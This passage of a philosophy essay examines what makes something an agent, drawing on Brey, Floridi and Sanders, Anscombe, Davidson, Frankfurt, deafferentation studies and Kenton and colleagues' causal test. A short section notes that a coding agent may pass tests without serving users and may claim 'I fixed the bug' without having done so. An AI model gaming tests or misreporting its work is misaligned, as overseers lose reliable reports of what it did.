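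Brey, like Soltanzadeh, judges a concept by its usefulness. A good concept should bring out something important without hiding something else important. Brey thinks calling artefacts agents fails this test because it hides the difference between actions and other events. We can explain why John drinks milk by his fear that he is dehydrating and his belief that milk will quench his thirst, but if he blinks because of sand in his eye, there is a cause and no such reason. We also treat people differently from things. We can argue with a reckless driver, but we can change a speed bump's effect only by rebuilding or removing it.

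Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson try to preserve this difference while still calling speed bumps agents. Speed bumps and potholes both slow cars down, but only the speed bump has that as its function, so they count only the speed bump as an agent. Brey replies that the speed bump's purpose comes entirely from people. The designers and traffic planners, not the speed bump, intended cars to slow down.

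He instead uses the term "moral factor" for anything in a network of people and things that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences someone's moral behaviour. A factor may be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. When the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that happens to slow traffic is an accidental positive one. Oil deliberately spilled on the road is an intentional negative factor. Human beings are both moral factors and moral agents, and only they bear responsibility.

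For speed bumps and ultrasound machines, this wording loses almost nothing. We can say that the ultrasound machine was a factor in one diagnosis and not in the other without believing that it became an agent when it moved between surgeries. Brey assigns the responsibility to people, so calling a product a factor shouldn't let a company treat the product's harmful behaviour as just another circumstance, like bad weather.

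The loss is greater with machines that guide their own behaviour. Brey's term "moral factor" covers both a pothole and a language-model agent that runs a project's tests, reads the errors and tries again. Calling the pothole accidental and the agent intentional doesn't capture this difference, because those words describe only what people meant each thing to do. Brey suggests "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can make moral decisions, but that excludes a chess program, which makes no moral decisions yet chooses its moves by predicting their results. His vocabulary has no separate term for systems that guide their behaviour by its effects without deliberating morally.

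### Measurable impact as one requirement

Impact can also be necessary for agency without being sufficient. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for calling an AI system an agent. The system must actively change its environment in lasting, measurable ways, pursue goals through several planned steps while adapting to circumstances, and keep an up-to-date representation of its environment across interactions. Bent wants a practical vocabulary for engineers and policymakers and deliberately does not try to revise the philosophical concept of agency.

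On Bent's criteria, a standard vacuum-cleaning robot is an agent. It cleans the floor, finds its way around obstacles, returns to its charger and stores a map. Basic chatbots and classification systems are not agents, so the scan-labelling program is not one either, although Soltanzadeh would rank it above any doctor who blindly followed it.

They differ partly over what counts as an impact. Bent holds that simple chatbots lack meaningful impact on their environment, though a chatbot's answer may persuade someone to stop taking a medicine. The person has to decide to act on the answer, but that doesn't seem to rule out impact, because Bent allows that a recommendation system may have enough impact through the behaviour of its users, who also decide what to click. Without a rule about effects that depend on other people's choices, it is hard to say whether a persuasive chatbot meets the requirement.

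A machine can satisfy the impact requirement without noticing its impact, because an outside observer may do the measuring. The requirement to keep track of the environment partly makes up for this. Bent's vacuum robot records where it has cleaned, so it registers something about what it has done, even if it can't tell whether the floor is now clean. That record, rather than the robot's impact, makes it a more convincing agent than the die.

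### Levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi's view that AI is a form of agency without intelligence has its roots in his earlier work with J. W. Sanders, which defined agents by their outward behaviour. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three criteria for agency, none of which requires a mind. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction at which it is considered.

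Floridi and Sanders, in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values and a statement of what it stands for, so a person's height in feet and the same person's height in metres are different observables. Someone tasting a wine may record its colour, sweetness and acidity, while someone buying it wants to know the maker, the vintage and the price. Each list determines which questions one can ask about the wine, and neither is the true description of it.

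Something can appear to have a property at one level of abstraction but not at another. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess while seeing only which pieces are in each column of the board, not where in the column they are. A rook that moves up its column seems to stay still, and whether a move captures a piece looks like a matter of chance, so the game seems almost random. This apparent randomness disappears when the view is combined with one that shows only the rows, because together they show the ordinary game.

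They think agency is relative in the same way. A rock absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night and slowly erodes, so over a long enough period it is interactive. Someone who glances at it for ten seconds from ten metres away will see none of this. Floridi and Sanders also consider a piece of software that learns. A user who sees only how it interacts with its surroundings will find it interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and therefore an agent. Someone who can read the code will see it as just following rules, and so won't consider it adaptable or an agent.

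### One heating controller at two levels

We can check this reasoning on an invented heating controller with an internal clock and a stored schedule. At first, it turns the heater on at six every morning. Whenever the owner turns the heat up before then, the controller moves the next day's start ten minutes earlier. After three such mornings, it starts at half past five.

The owner's level of abstraction contains the time of day, the position of the dial and whether the heater is on. The engineer's level contains these and the stored schedule and the program's code.

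| Criterion | Owner's level | Engineer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes: the owner turns the dial and the heater comes on | Yes, for the same reason |
| Autonomous | Yes: the heater comes on in the morning with nobody touching it | Yes: the clock that starts it is part of the device |
| Adaptable | Yes: the rule was "start at six" and is now "start at half past five" | No: the schedule has changed, but the program that changes it has not |
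| Agent | Yes | No |

A little notation shows why adaptability disappears. Let *x* be the state of the heater, *u* the inputs (the time and the dial) and *s* the stored schedule. The owner, who can't see *s*, describes the controller with a rule that varies from day to day:

next *x* = *f*<sub>day</sub>(*x*, *u*)

The engineer counts the schedule as part of the state and needs only one rule, which never varies:

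next (*x*, *s*) = *F*(*x*, *s*, *u*)

The owner sees a change of rule where the engineer sees a change of state under a fixed rule. Both descriptions apply to any device that changes its rules by a fixed procedure, however complicated. They also apply to people if human learning follows some fixed procedure in the brain. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) makes a similar point in reply to the claim that a machine's behaviour is really its designer's doing. If tracing behaviour to a lower-level explanation removed moral agency, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that humans aren't moral agents either.

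That is a fair warning against treating the engineer's description as the only real one. But if we refuse to choose between descriptions, the owner and the engineer give opposite answers about the same controller and both are right. If the owner reads the manual and adopts the engineer's level, the controller is no longer an agent in her description, though it heats the house just as before. Floridi and Sanders would say that a level should suit the purpose of the inquiry. We then need to know which level suits the question of whether something acts, and we can't use the three criteria to decide, because they apply only after we have chosen a level.

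### Morality as a threshold

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* extends the method to moral agents. After choosing their observables, observers can set a threshold on them. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any action violates it. The article calls this "mind-less morality" because it doesn't refer to feelings, free will or mental states. It works best for software, where the observables are often numbers.

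Suppose a hospital decides that an automatic drug pump must never deliver more than 10 milligrams an hour. A pump that always stays within the limit counts as good, but one that delivers 10.1 milligrams in a single hour counts as evil, which seems a strong word for such a small fault. Floridi later softened this, writing that an agent is evil insofar as its actions violate the threshold. The choice of observables raises a more serious problem. If the hospital records doses but not patients' condition, a pump that gives a permitted dose to someone fatally allergic to the drug still counts as good.

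This account still relies on evaluation, but the observers do it when they decide what to record and where to set the limit. The pump doesn't need to know that there is a limit. This is a sensible way to inspect pumps, and people could inspect doctors in the same way. But it shows only that an agent's conduct can meet a moral standard without the agent applying that standard, which few people would have denied. It doesn't settle whether something that applies no standards at all is an agent.

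Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, which lets them call a pump a moral agent without blaming it. Floridi explains the distinction with the parents of a serial killer in his thirties. People may blame the parents bitterly and hold them responsible for how he turned out, but the parents won't go to prison, because he is the one accountable for the murders. In the same way, engineers can be responsible for how they design an artificial agent while the agent is accountable for what it does.

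Not everyone separates accountability from responsibility like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. Brey treats accountability as a kind of responsibility, so for him a machine that can't be responsible can't be accountable either. He thinks that removing responsibility from the idea of a moral agent gives up too much. Unlike the pump, the son in Floridi's example can also answer for his crimes, understand the charge and suffer the punishment. For the pump, accountability seems to mean only that we trace the overdose to it and then repair or replace it, which Moor would call holding it causally responsible.

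### The designer's objection, and Lucas's

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, instead use levels of abstraction to highlight differences between computers and human moral agents. They also criticise Floridi and Sanders for defining autonomy, accountability and responsibility without exploring questions that the designers of such systems must answer. One is whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

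The heating controller suggests why designers should be wary of saying yes. Suppose a version of it learns from its owner's long absences to leave the heating off, and one winter the pipes freeze. At the owner's level, the controller did change its own rule, but this doesn't excuse the designer, who decided how the rule could change and could have forbidden temperatures near freezing. A more elaborate system might change in ways nobody could have foreseen in detail, but someone still chose to release a system that could do so.

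Floridi agrees that treating an artificial agent as a moral agent doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility, but his comparison of creators with parents makes the creator's share look small. Parents influence a child who would have learned and grown up in any case. A designer can often write the procedure by which the agent learns, test it beforehand and build limits into it, which parents can't do with a child.

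In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas criticises the framework more broadly, including its three criteria, its threshold functions and its use of computing concepts, such as state transitions, to characterise moral agents. Lucas reads Floridi and Sanders as holding that a moral agent is essentially a system viewed at a particular level of abstraction. If that reading is right, their account may count far too many things as moral agents, since almost anything is a system and we are free to choose the level.

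One of Floridi and Sanders's own examples is awkward for their account. If we leave gravity and air resistance out of the description, a swinging pendulum appears to move on its own, so it is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. They say that it becomes adaptable once we include air resistance, and interactive once we also observe the whistling sound it makes in the air. A whistling pendulum therefore meets all three of their criteria. Extra detail makes the pendulum an agent, whereas it stopped the learning software from counting as one. They could reply that no sensible inquiry would describe a pendulum this way, but it is unclear what would make the description wrong unless we already had some idea of what an agent is and knew that pendulums aren't agents.

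### Does adaptability require outcome monitoring?

Adaptability, the most demanding of the three criteria, requires only that the rules can change, whatever changes them. It doesn't require outcome monitoring, though it may sound as if it does because we usually adapt by seeing how things turn out. The pendulum counts as adaptable because the air slows it down, even though it registers nothing.

Learning from information isn't enough either. Suppose the hospital retrains its image classifier every month on new scans that doctors have labelled. The classifier's way of assigning labels changes, so it is adaptable at a level that hides the training procedure. It learns which scans show tumours from the doctors' labels, which would be the same if every patient had gone untreated or if nobody had used the classifier that month. The classifier therefore adapts without receiving any information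 about the effects of its own labels.

The heating controller is a harder case. Its owner turns up the heat at half past five because the house is cold, and it is cold partly because the controller left the heater off, so her correction carries some information about a result of the controller's behaviour. But the controller would move its schedule by the same ten minutes if she had turned up the heat because she had left a window open or had a fever. The owner also makes the only judgement involved, that the room is too cold.

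A second version of the controller has a thermometer and a target temperature. If the house is still cold at six, it starts ten minutes earlier the next day, and if the house warms up too soon, it starts later. If someone installed a more powerful boiler, it would learn to start later without anyone touching the dial. Floridi and Sanders's criteria classify both versions the same way at the owner's level, although only the second checks what its heating has achieved and corrects itself.

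Floridi later remarks that AI systems can learn to do better. This seems to require something closer to the thermometer version, because "better" implies a measure of success and some information about the results. A person can still supply both, as the owner does when turning the dial.

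## Must an agent know or monitor what it is doing?

The heating controller with a thermometer checks what its heating has achieved. We can use human action to test whether every agent must do the same, because people are clearly agents. If people often act without knowing or checking what they are bringing about, then a machine's lack of such knowledge or checking doesn't by itself show that it isn't an agent.

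### Knowledge without observation

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people who act intentionally know what they are doing "without observation". A woman sawing a plank can say that she is sawing it, and why, without watching herself to find out. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, Anscombe was extending Wittgenstein's idea about how people know the position of their limbs. For example, you can usually tell with your eyes shut that your legs are crossed. An onlooker has to see the sawing to know about it, but Anscombe thought the woman's own knowledge was part of what made her sawing intentional. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, states the resulting thesis that, necessarily, someone is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

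Anscombe's view doesn't support the exclusion argument, which holds that an end guides behaviour only if the system registers the behaviour's effects. Her point was that agents don't need to monitor outcomes to know what they are doing. A machine that learned what it was doing only from its sensors would know it only as an onlooker does. So even if she is right about people, it doesn't follow that an agent must perceive its effects.

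### Ten carbon copies

Davidson thought Anscombe's thesis was too strong. In his example, a man writes on a stack of paper with carbon sheets between the pages, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He isn't confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom page. If it is, Davidson says, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

If Davidson is right, someone can do a thing intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. But the example doesn't rule out weaker requirements. The man knows that he is writing and that he is pressing hard, and Davidson held in *Agency* that an agent must know what he is doing under some description. The man can also monitor the result by lifting the pages and looking.

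Michael Thompson and Will Small defend Anscombe by considering what the man making ten copies would do if the last few pages came out blank. As Kirley explains their argument, he would normally set aside the good copies and write again on the remaining sheets. On their view, he is making ten copies the whole time, and he can know this even if his first attempt isn't marking every sheet, just as you can know that you are driving to a friend's house while you take a wrong turn. He knows that the job is under way, not that one round of writing will finish it. This reading also helps with a difficulty Kneer describes in *Success and Knowledge in action*, which is that while someone is still acting, there is not yet any fact about whether she will succeed.

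But the man may have only one try. In that case, Thompson and Small accept that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. If all ten come out, he was lucky, like someone who buys a winning lottery ticket.

Kirley replies that the man's success would show an ability he could use again, whereas a lottery win shows no ability. On this view, Thompson and Small confuse luck with surprise. Suppose a game lets you win by rolling any number on a die except the one you picked. You will probably win, and it won't surprise you, but it is still luck. An anxious dancer may be amazed to get through a difficult move she has often managed in practice, yet she performs it intentionally because she knows how to do it.

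Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think Davidson's example invites the lottery comparison because it doesn't show how much control the man has. They use a baseball example instead. In 2003, Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, so he got a hit in about 36% of his official attempts, compared with about 26% for the average player. His skill explains the difference, so it is natural to say that he got many of those hits intentionally. But even if he correctly believed in mid-swing that he was getting a hit, he didn't know it, because he failed nearly two times in three. Intentional action tolerates more failure than knowledge, which requires that one could not easily have been wrong.

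John Schwenkler accepts that such counterexamples exist but considers them unusual. Shepherd and Carter find them in everyday life, as when a cook tries to crack eggs without spilling any yolk and often fails. Their examples seem to refute the thesis as Kirley states it. A defender can still say that Pujols knows he is swinging at the ball, but this is only knowledge of his attempt and doesn't extend to the swing's effects.

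### Effects that the agent never notices

Unlike the man with the carbon paper, who wanted the copies, the man who alerts the prowler has no idea that anyone is there. Philosophers disagree about how many actions he performs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and Davidson count one event, which is intentional as "turning on the light" but not as "alerting the burglar". Alvin Goldman counts two actions, the first of which, turning on the light, generates the second, alerting the burglar. On both views the man alerts the prowler, because he does so by intentionally turning on the light.

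A person can do something without noticing it. A man who flicks a light switch at midnight and unknowingly alerts a prowler does so at midnight, even if he doesn't find footprints until breakfast, or never finds them because rain has washed them away. A requirement to perceive all of one's effects therefore fails for people, and it would be unfair to impose it only on machines.

This doesn't make the hospital's scan-labelling program an agent. If nothing the program does is intentional, or guided by a goal in some simpler way, the patients' recoveries are not its doing, even if it receives data about them.

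### Guidance instead of knowledge

The standard theory looks for the mental states that caused a movement, whereas Frankfurt looked for guidance during the movement. His full definition of purposive behaviour, which Di Nucci quotes, requires adjustments that compensate for interference, and it requires that whatever explains the interference not also explain the adjustments. Suppose a gust of wind blows a rolling ball against a wall and the ball bounces back onto its path. The return compensates for the gust, but the gust also explains the return, so the ball's rolling isn't purposive.

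Purposive behaviour is action only if the agent guides it. Frankfurt gives the example of the pupil, which widens as the light fades. The widening serves a purpose, but it is not an action because a mechanism in the eye guides it rather than the person.

Di Nucci explains why it matters that guidance can be passive, as it is for the driver coasting downhill. If guiding were itself something the driver had to do, we would be explaining action in terms of another action.

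In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this account conflicts with Frankfurt's own earlier work. In 1969 Frankfurt imagined someone who stands ready to force a man to act in a certain way, but never has to, because the man chooses to act that way himself. The man seems to act, and to be responsible for it, although he could not have done otherwise. We can adapt this to the coasting car. Suppose a hidden device would lock the steering the moment the driver tried to turn the wheel, but he never tries. He can't intervene, yet he seems to be guiding the car just as before.

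One possible solution is to distinguish general from specific abilities. Ben, the swimmer tied to a chair, still has the general ability to swim. The driver likewise keeps his general ability to notice a drift and correct it, though the device would stop him from using it here. If a general ability is enough for guidance, a system has to be the kind of thing that detects and corrects errors, even if something outside it would block the correction this time.

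If spiders have no intentions, Davidson would have to deny that Frankfurt's spider acts, so the example also counts against him. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders have none. Either way, the spider can correct its steps without knowing anything about them in Anscombe's sense.

### Acts that nobody can correct

A throw is a harder case for Frankfurt because once a basketball leaves a player's hands, the player can't change its path, however ready they are to intervene. Shepherd and Carter still count a shot that goes in as intentional, even though Michael Jordan made only about half of his attempts at game-winning shots.

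Frankfurt could say that the player guides only the movement of his arms, and that the ball's flight is an effect of that movement. Scoring would still be something the player does, by Davidson's reasoning. But some movements are themselves too fast to leave much time for correction. A 90-mile-an-hour pitch reaches home plate in less than half a second, and the batter has to see it, decide whether to swing, and swing in that time.

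Much of the guidance must therefore happen in advance. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* describes how the brain can compare a movement's predicted effects with its commands, and adjust the commands before the effects occur. Practice also helps, because a player learns to shoot better by seeing thousands of shots miss. If someone blindfolded him just after he released the ball, he would still have taken the shot. An agent doesn't need to monitor the result of each act, though monitoring earlier results helped to produce the skill.

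The image classifier differs from a player in the feedback it gets, though it may seem to qualify too, since training also corrected its errors and giving a label is perhaps its version of a throw. A player who sees that he has missed to the left can aim further right next time, but the classifier gets no feedback, in use or in training, on what its labels did to patients.

### Moving without feeling the movement

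Evidence can partly settle what a person can do without any feedback about an ongoing movement. A man known in the literature as IW lost his sense of touch and limb position from the neck down at age 19, after a viral infection. His motor nerves still worked, but at first he could not control his movements. Over several years, he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and planning every action.

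In *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017) hid the man's hand from view and supported his forearm. An experimenter turned his wrist to a random angle, which he could neither see nor feel, and he then tried to point the wrist at a target light. He missed by an average of 5.14 degrees, compared with 4.8 degrees for people with normal sensation in a very similar task.

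IW could not explain how he did it, but in the recordings he often moved his wrist to a central position first and then outwards to the target, which suggests he didn't need to know where it had started. When the experimenters told him to go straight to the target, his average error rose to 8.58 degrees and his final positions varied nearly three times as much.

IW is only one man, with unusual practice, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all agents. He moved his wrist on purpose and fairly accurately while receiving no information about how the movement was going. He could do this because he had learned what his commands would do, so in the terms used here he had an outcome model but no outcome monitoring.

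However, he could not live like that for long. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that IW relies on sight and motor imagery to plan every movement, and that even a head cold forces him to go to bed. Another patient, GO, could tap his fingers and trace shapes while watching his hands, but *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* reports that he could no longer do so after about 30 seconds without sight. A person can act briefly without feedback, but errors build up, so longer tasks require some way of checking for them.

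### How people come to feel that they did something

So far, "monitoring" has meant detecting and correcting errors. People also have a feeling of being in control of what they do, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes this feeling from the facts of agency, meaning who did what. The best-known explanation of the feeling is the comparator model:

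1. The brain sends a command to the muscles.
2. It also sends a copy of the command to an internal model, which predicts what the senses will report.
3. The movement produces actual feedback.
4. The brain subtracts the feedback from the prediction. If nothing is left over, the person feels that the movement was her own.

Suppose a woman turns her wrist 20 degrees with her eyes shut. If her brain predicts a turn of 20 degrees and her senses register 20, the turn feels like hers. If someone nudges her hand and her senses register 25, the 5-degree difference suggests an outside cause. The idea of comparing predicted and sensed movement goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who used it to explain why the world doesn't seem to jump whenever we move our eyes.

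Haggard describes two difficulties. The first is that the comparison produces no signal when all goes well, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. The second is that the feeling depends partly on what happens after the action. When people press a key that causes a tone, they tend to judge the two events as closer together in time than they were. If a tone usually follows the key press, the press seems later than it was even when no tone comes, which suggests prediction. If the tone is less likely, the press seems later only when the tone does come, so people seem to work out partly after the event that they did something.

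People also miss much of what their own bodies do. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026) had people steer a cursor to a target, with a joystick or by leaning, while a computer bent the cursor's path by up to 30 degrees. Participants corrected for the bend, yet the study estimated that they would still accept the bent path as their own movement half the time at about 27 degrees for the hand and 22 for the whole body. They also rejected about one in ten paths that the computer had not altered. Their brains were monitoring and correcting movements that they could not describe accurately, so if an agent must monitor its actions, it need not do so consciously.

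### Feeling like an agent and being one

Illness and illusion can make a person's sense of control even less accurate. Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control. One patient quoted in *Agency and Anxiety* believed that someone had put a computer in his brain, and said it was "as if I were being steered around". According to the comparator model, a faulty prediction makes the patient's own movement seem to come from elsewhere even though he intended it. But a general fault should affect every movement, and *The experience of agency* points out that these delusions come and go, and mostly concern emotionally or morally charged acts, such as causing an accident, rather than brushing one's teeth.

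Healthy people can also attribute their own actions to someone else. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a disabled person at a keyboard and tries to amplify the person's small movements into key presses. Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, reports that helpers who were writing the answers themselves firmly believed they were passing on the other person's answers, even when that person was a stooge making random movements.

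People can also believe they are doing something when they are not. After damage to the right side of the brain, some people with a paralysed left arm insist that they can move it and are moving it. In an experiment with a modern version of a Ouija board, participants believed they had moved a cursor when someone working with the experimenters had moved it.

| Case | Is the person guiding the movement? | Does it feel like the person's own act? |
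|---|---|---|
| Delusion of control | Usually | No |
| Facilitated communication | Yes | No |
| Anarchic hand | Hardly or not at all | No |
| Unrecognised paralysis | There is no movement to guide | Yes |
| Cursor moved by a stooge | No | Yes |

In anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow frontal lobe damage, a person's hand reaches for nearby objects and the person experiences the movement as involuntary. Someone with a delusion of control may describe a similar experience, but he usually does what he intended, while the person with the anarchic hand has lost control of it. Neither feels that he is making the movement, so we can't use that feeling to tell which of them is acting. We have to find out which of them can start, stop and correct the movement.

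Frith goes further and holds that the experience of agency comes from talking with other people about what we do, so other animals don't have it. He still accepts that many animals choose actions flexibly for the sake of their results. Even if he is wrong about what animals experience, the human cases show that acting and feeling like an agent can each occur without the other.

### The thermostat, the chess program and the coding agent

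A system must still be able to detect when the effect it aims at is going wrong and adjust what it does. It need not do so in every act, be aware of doing so, or track the further consequences.

This fits a recent effort to understand simpler agents in their own terms. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of more elementary forms, and asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency. Her earlier article *Action*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the examples of a cat pouncing on a mouse and an infant reaching for a toy. Both behave purposefully, though perhaps neither has an intention that could serve as a step in reasoning. Their goals may instead take a perceptual, motor or map-like form. She also reports the view that every kind of action requires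 some control over what one is doing. We can look for such control in a machine before deciding whether it has beliefs.

A thermostat monitors the temperature of a room and turns the heater on if someone opens a window and lets in the cold. This meets both parts of Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour, because the heating compensates for the cold and is explained by the thermostat rather than the open window. The widening of a pupil also meets the definition, but Frankfurt could deny that it is an action because the eye belongs to a person who isn't guiding it. A thermostat doesn't belong to a larger agent in that way. We could say that the whole device guides the heating, or that it contains a guiding mechanism but no agent. Frankfurt's account doesn't settle which, because he was classifying the movements of creatures he already took to be agents.

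Pacherie mentions that guidance could be defined more strictly, by tying it to abilities such as holding information in memory, switching between tasks and inhibiting a response. The thermostat would not meet this definition, and Frankfurt's spider might not either.

Whether the chess program meets the requirement depends on how it is connected to the board. Suppose a person moves the pieces for it and puts its bishop on the wrong square. If the program receives the actual position before each turn, it will plan from that position. If it receives only its opponent's moves and keeps its own record of the board, it will keep planning from the wrong position, perhaps until the opponent makes a move that is illegal according to that record. Both versions search equally well, but only the first can reliably detect that a move has gone wrong.

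The coding agent meets the requirement more clearly, at least while its aim is to make the tests pass. When a test fails, it tries again, much as the man with the carbon paper does when the bottom page is blank. If the test software crashed, the agent's next edit would resemble the man's single try. It might succeed, but the agent would have no way to confirm it. In passing the tests, the agent may also annoy the software's users. If its task was only to pass the tests, that annoyance is a further effect, like alerting the prowler. If its task was to make the software easier to use, the tests may be a poor way to monitor whether it is succeeding.

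A coding agent may also print "I fixed the bug". The human cases give us reason not to treat this as proof, since people can sincerely claim acts they never performed and disown acts they did. A log of the edits and test results is better evidence of what the system did and whether it corrected its mistakes.

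## Responding to one's own effects: causal tests and outcome models

A log of a coding agent's edits shows what the agent did, but not what it would have done if its edits had had different effects. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent depends on the latter, because they define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. They also turn this definition into a test that researchers can run experimentally, at least in simple settings.

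### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can move as it chose and find the cheese there, or it can slip left when the cheese happens to be on the left:

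0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The same sum for choosing left is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

An ordinary causal model of this situation has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a "mechanism variable", which sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's policy. For the position, it is the chance that the mouse moves as chosen, and for the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

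An experimenter can interfere in two ways. An object-level intervention changes a variable on one occasion, as when the experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it in the left-hand square. The mouse has no chance to prepare for this, so its policy stays the same. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable is determined from then on. For example, the experimenter might start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The mouse adapts over many rounds, and the experimenter records its policy once its behaviour settles.

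| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose a mouse on slippery ice must choose left or right to reach cheese on the right. Left becomes the better choice if the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose. If the experimenter makes both changes, right is better again. A simpler creature that always headed for where it had last found cheese would cope when the cheese moved, but not when the ice changed. Changing the ice is therefore the better test of whether an animal responds to the effects of its own actions.

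Some changes can't show whether the mouse is responsive. If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls only to 0.6, choosing right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45, so even a perfectly responsive mouse will keep choosing right. The experimenter has to make a different action best and give the mouse a way to find that out.

The method can also show what a system is trying to achieve. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also arrange for the mouse's choices to have no effect on anything. If the mouse still changed its policy whenever the cheese moved, it would not be doing so for the sake of the results.

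Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always adopts the best policy available to it. Mice don't always do this, so a real experiment could miss an agent that adapts slowly or badly.

### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. Yet the same thermostat met Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour, because it compensates for an open window. These verdicts are compatible because they concern different changes. An open window changes the temperature, which the thermostat measures. Altering the heater changes the effect of switching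 it on, which the thermostat cannot detect, so it monitors an outcome without responding to changes in how its own actions affect that outcome.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze the policy after training. A frozen policy may react differently to thousands of situations, but it would generally keep acting the same way if its actions began to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

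The thermostat also passes if we include the people who made it. If the designers had known that the heater cooled the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

However, this is a fact about the larger system. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together also pass the test. That doesn't show that the rock is trying to stop the water, because the purpose comes from the plumber, just as the purpose of Brey's speed bump comes from people.

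A trained policy is a harder case because no person chose its actions one by one. An automatic process shaped them according to the effects of earlier actions. In this respect, the frozen policy resembles the blindfolded basketball player, whose shot depends on feedback from years of practice. But the player can go back to practising if someone moves the basket, whereas the policy stays the same until someone retrains it.

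MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, suggest that adaptation comes in degrees and happens at different speeds. A person who feels cold can put on a coat, whereas a species takes many generations to evolve thicker fur. On this view, design and training are slow kinds of adaptation, and we can ask how quickly and how well a system adapts. But no individual animal evolves thicker fur, however well the fur suits the climate. To decide whether an individual is an agent, we should count only the adaptation that takes place in that individual.

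### Adapting within a context

A language-model agent's behavior can change as it works, even though its parameters usually stay fixed during use. Its output also depends on its context, the text the model receives as input, which grows as the agent works. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt.

Suppose the coding agent's editing tool starts counting lines from zero instead of one. The agent asks to change line 5, and the tool changes the sixth line. The agent rereads the file, finds the mistake, and from then on subtracts one from every line number. It seems to pass the test, because it found out that its actions had begun to have different effects and changed how it acts.

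If we treat each edit as a round, the coding agent adapts in the same way as the mouse. In the mouse experiment, "policy" means what the mouse does in a single round, and earlier rounds can change it. Someone could instead define a policy as a mapping from everything observed so far to the next action, and object that the agent's policy never changed because the model's parameters fix that mapping. The heating controller raised the same problem, when the owner saw a change of rule and the engineer saw a change of state under a fixed rule. But this objection would also disqualify the mouse if its brain follows fixed laws.

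The agent may fail if we treat each session as a round, because unless it keeps notes, it will start the next session by counting from one and have to find the problem again. An experimenter should also check why the agent changed its behavior. If a user had written "subtract one from every line number", the agent might have obeyed even if the subtraction made every edit land in the wrong place. The change is better evidence of responsiveness if the agent learns only what the tool now does and works out the correction itself.

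### Empowerment: influence that a system could detect

A system can respond to its effects only if some of them reach its sensors. An older measure, empowerment, captures how much they could. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat the link between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends an action into the world and receives a reading. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that the reading can carry, on average, about the action:

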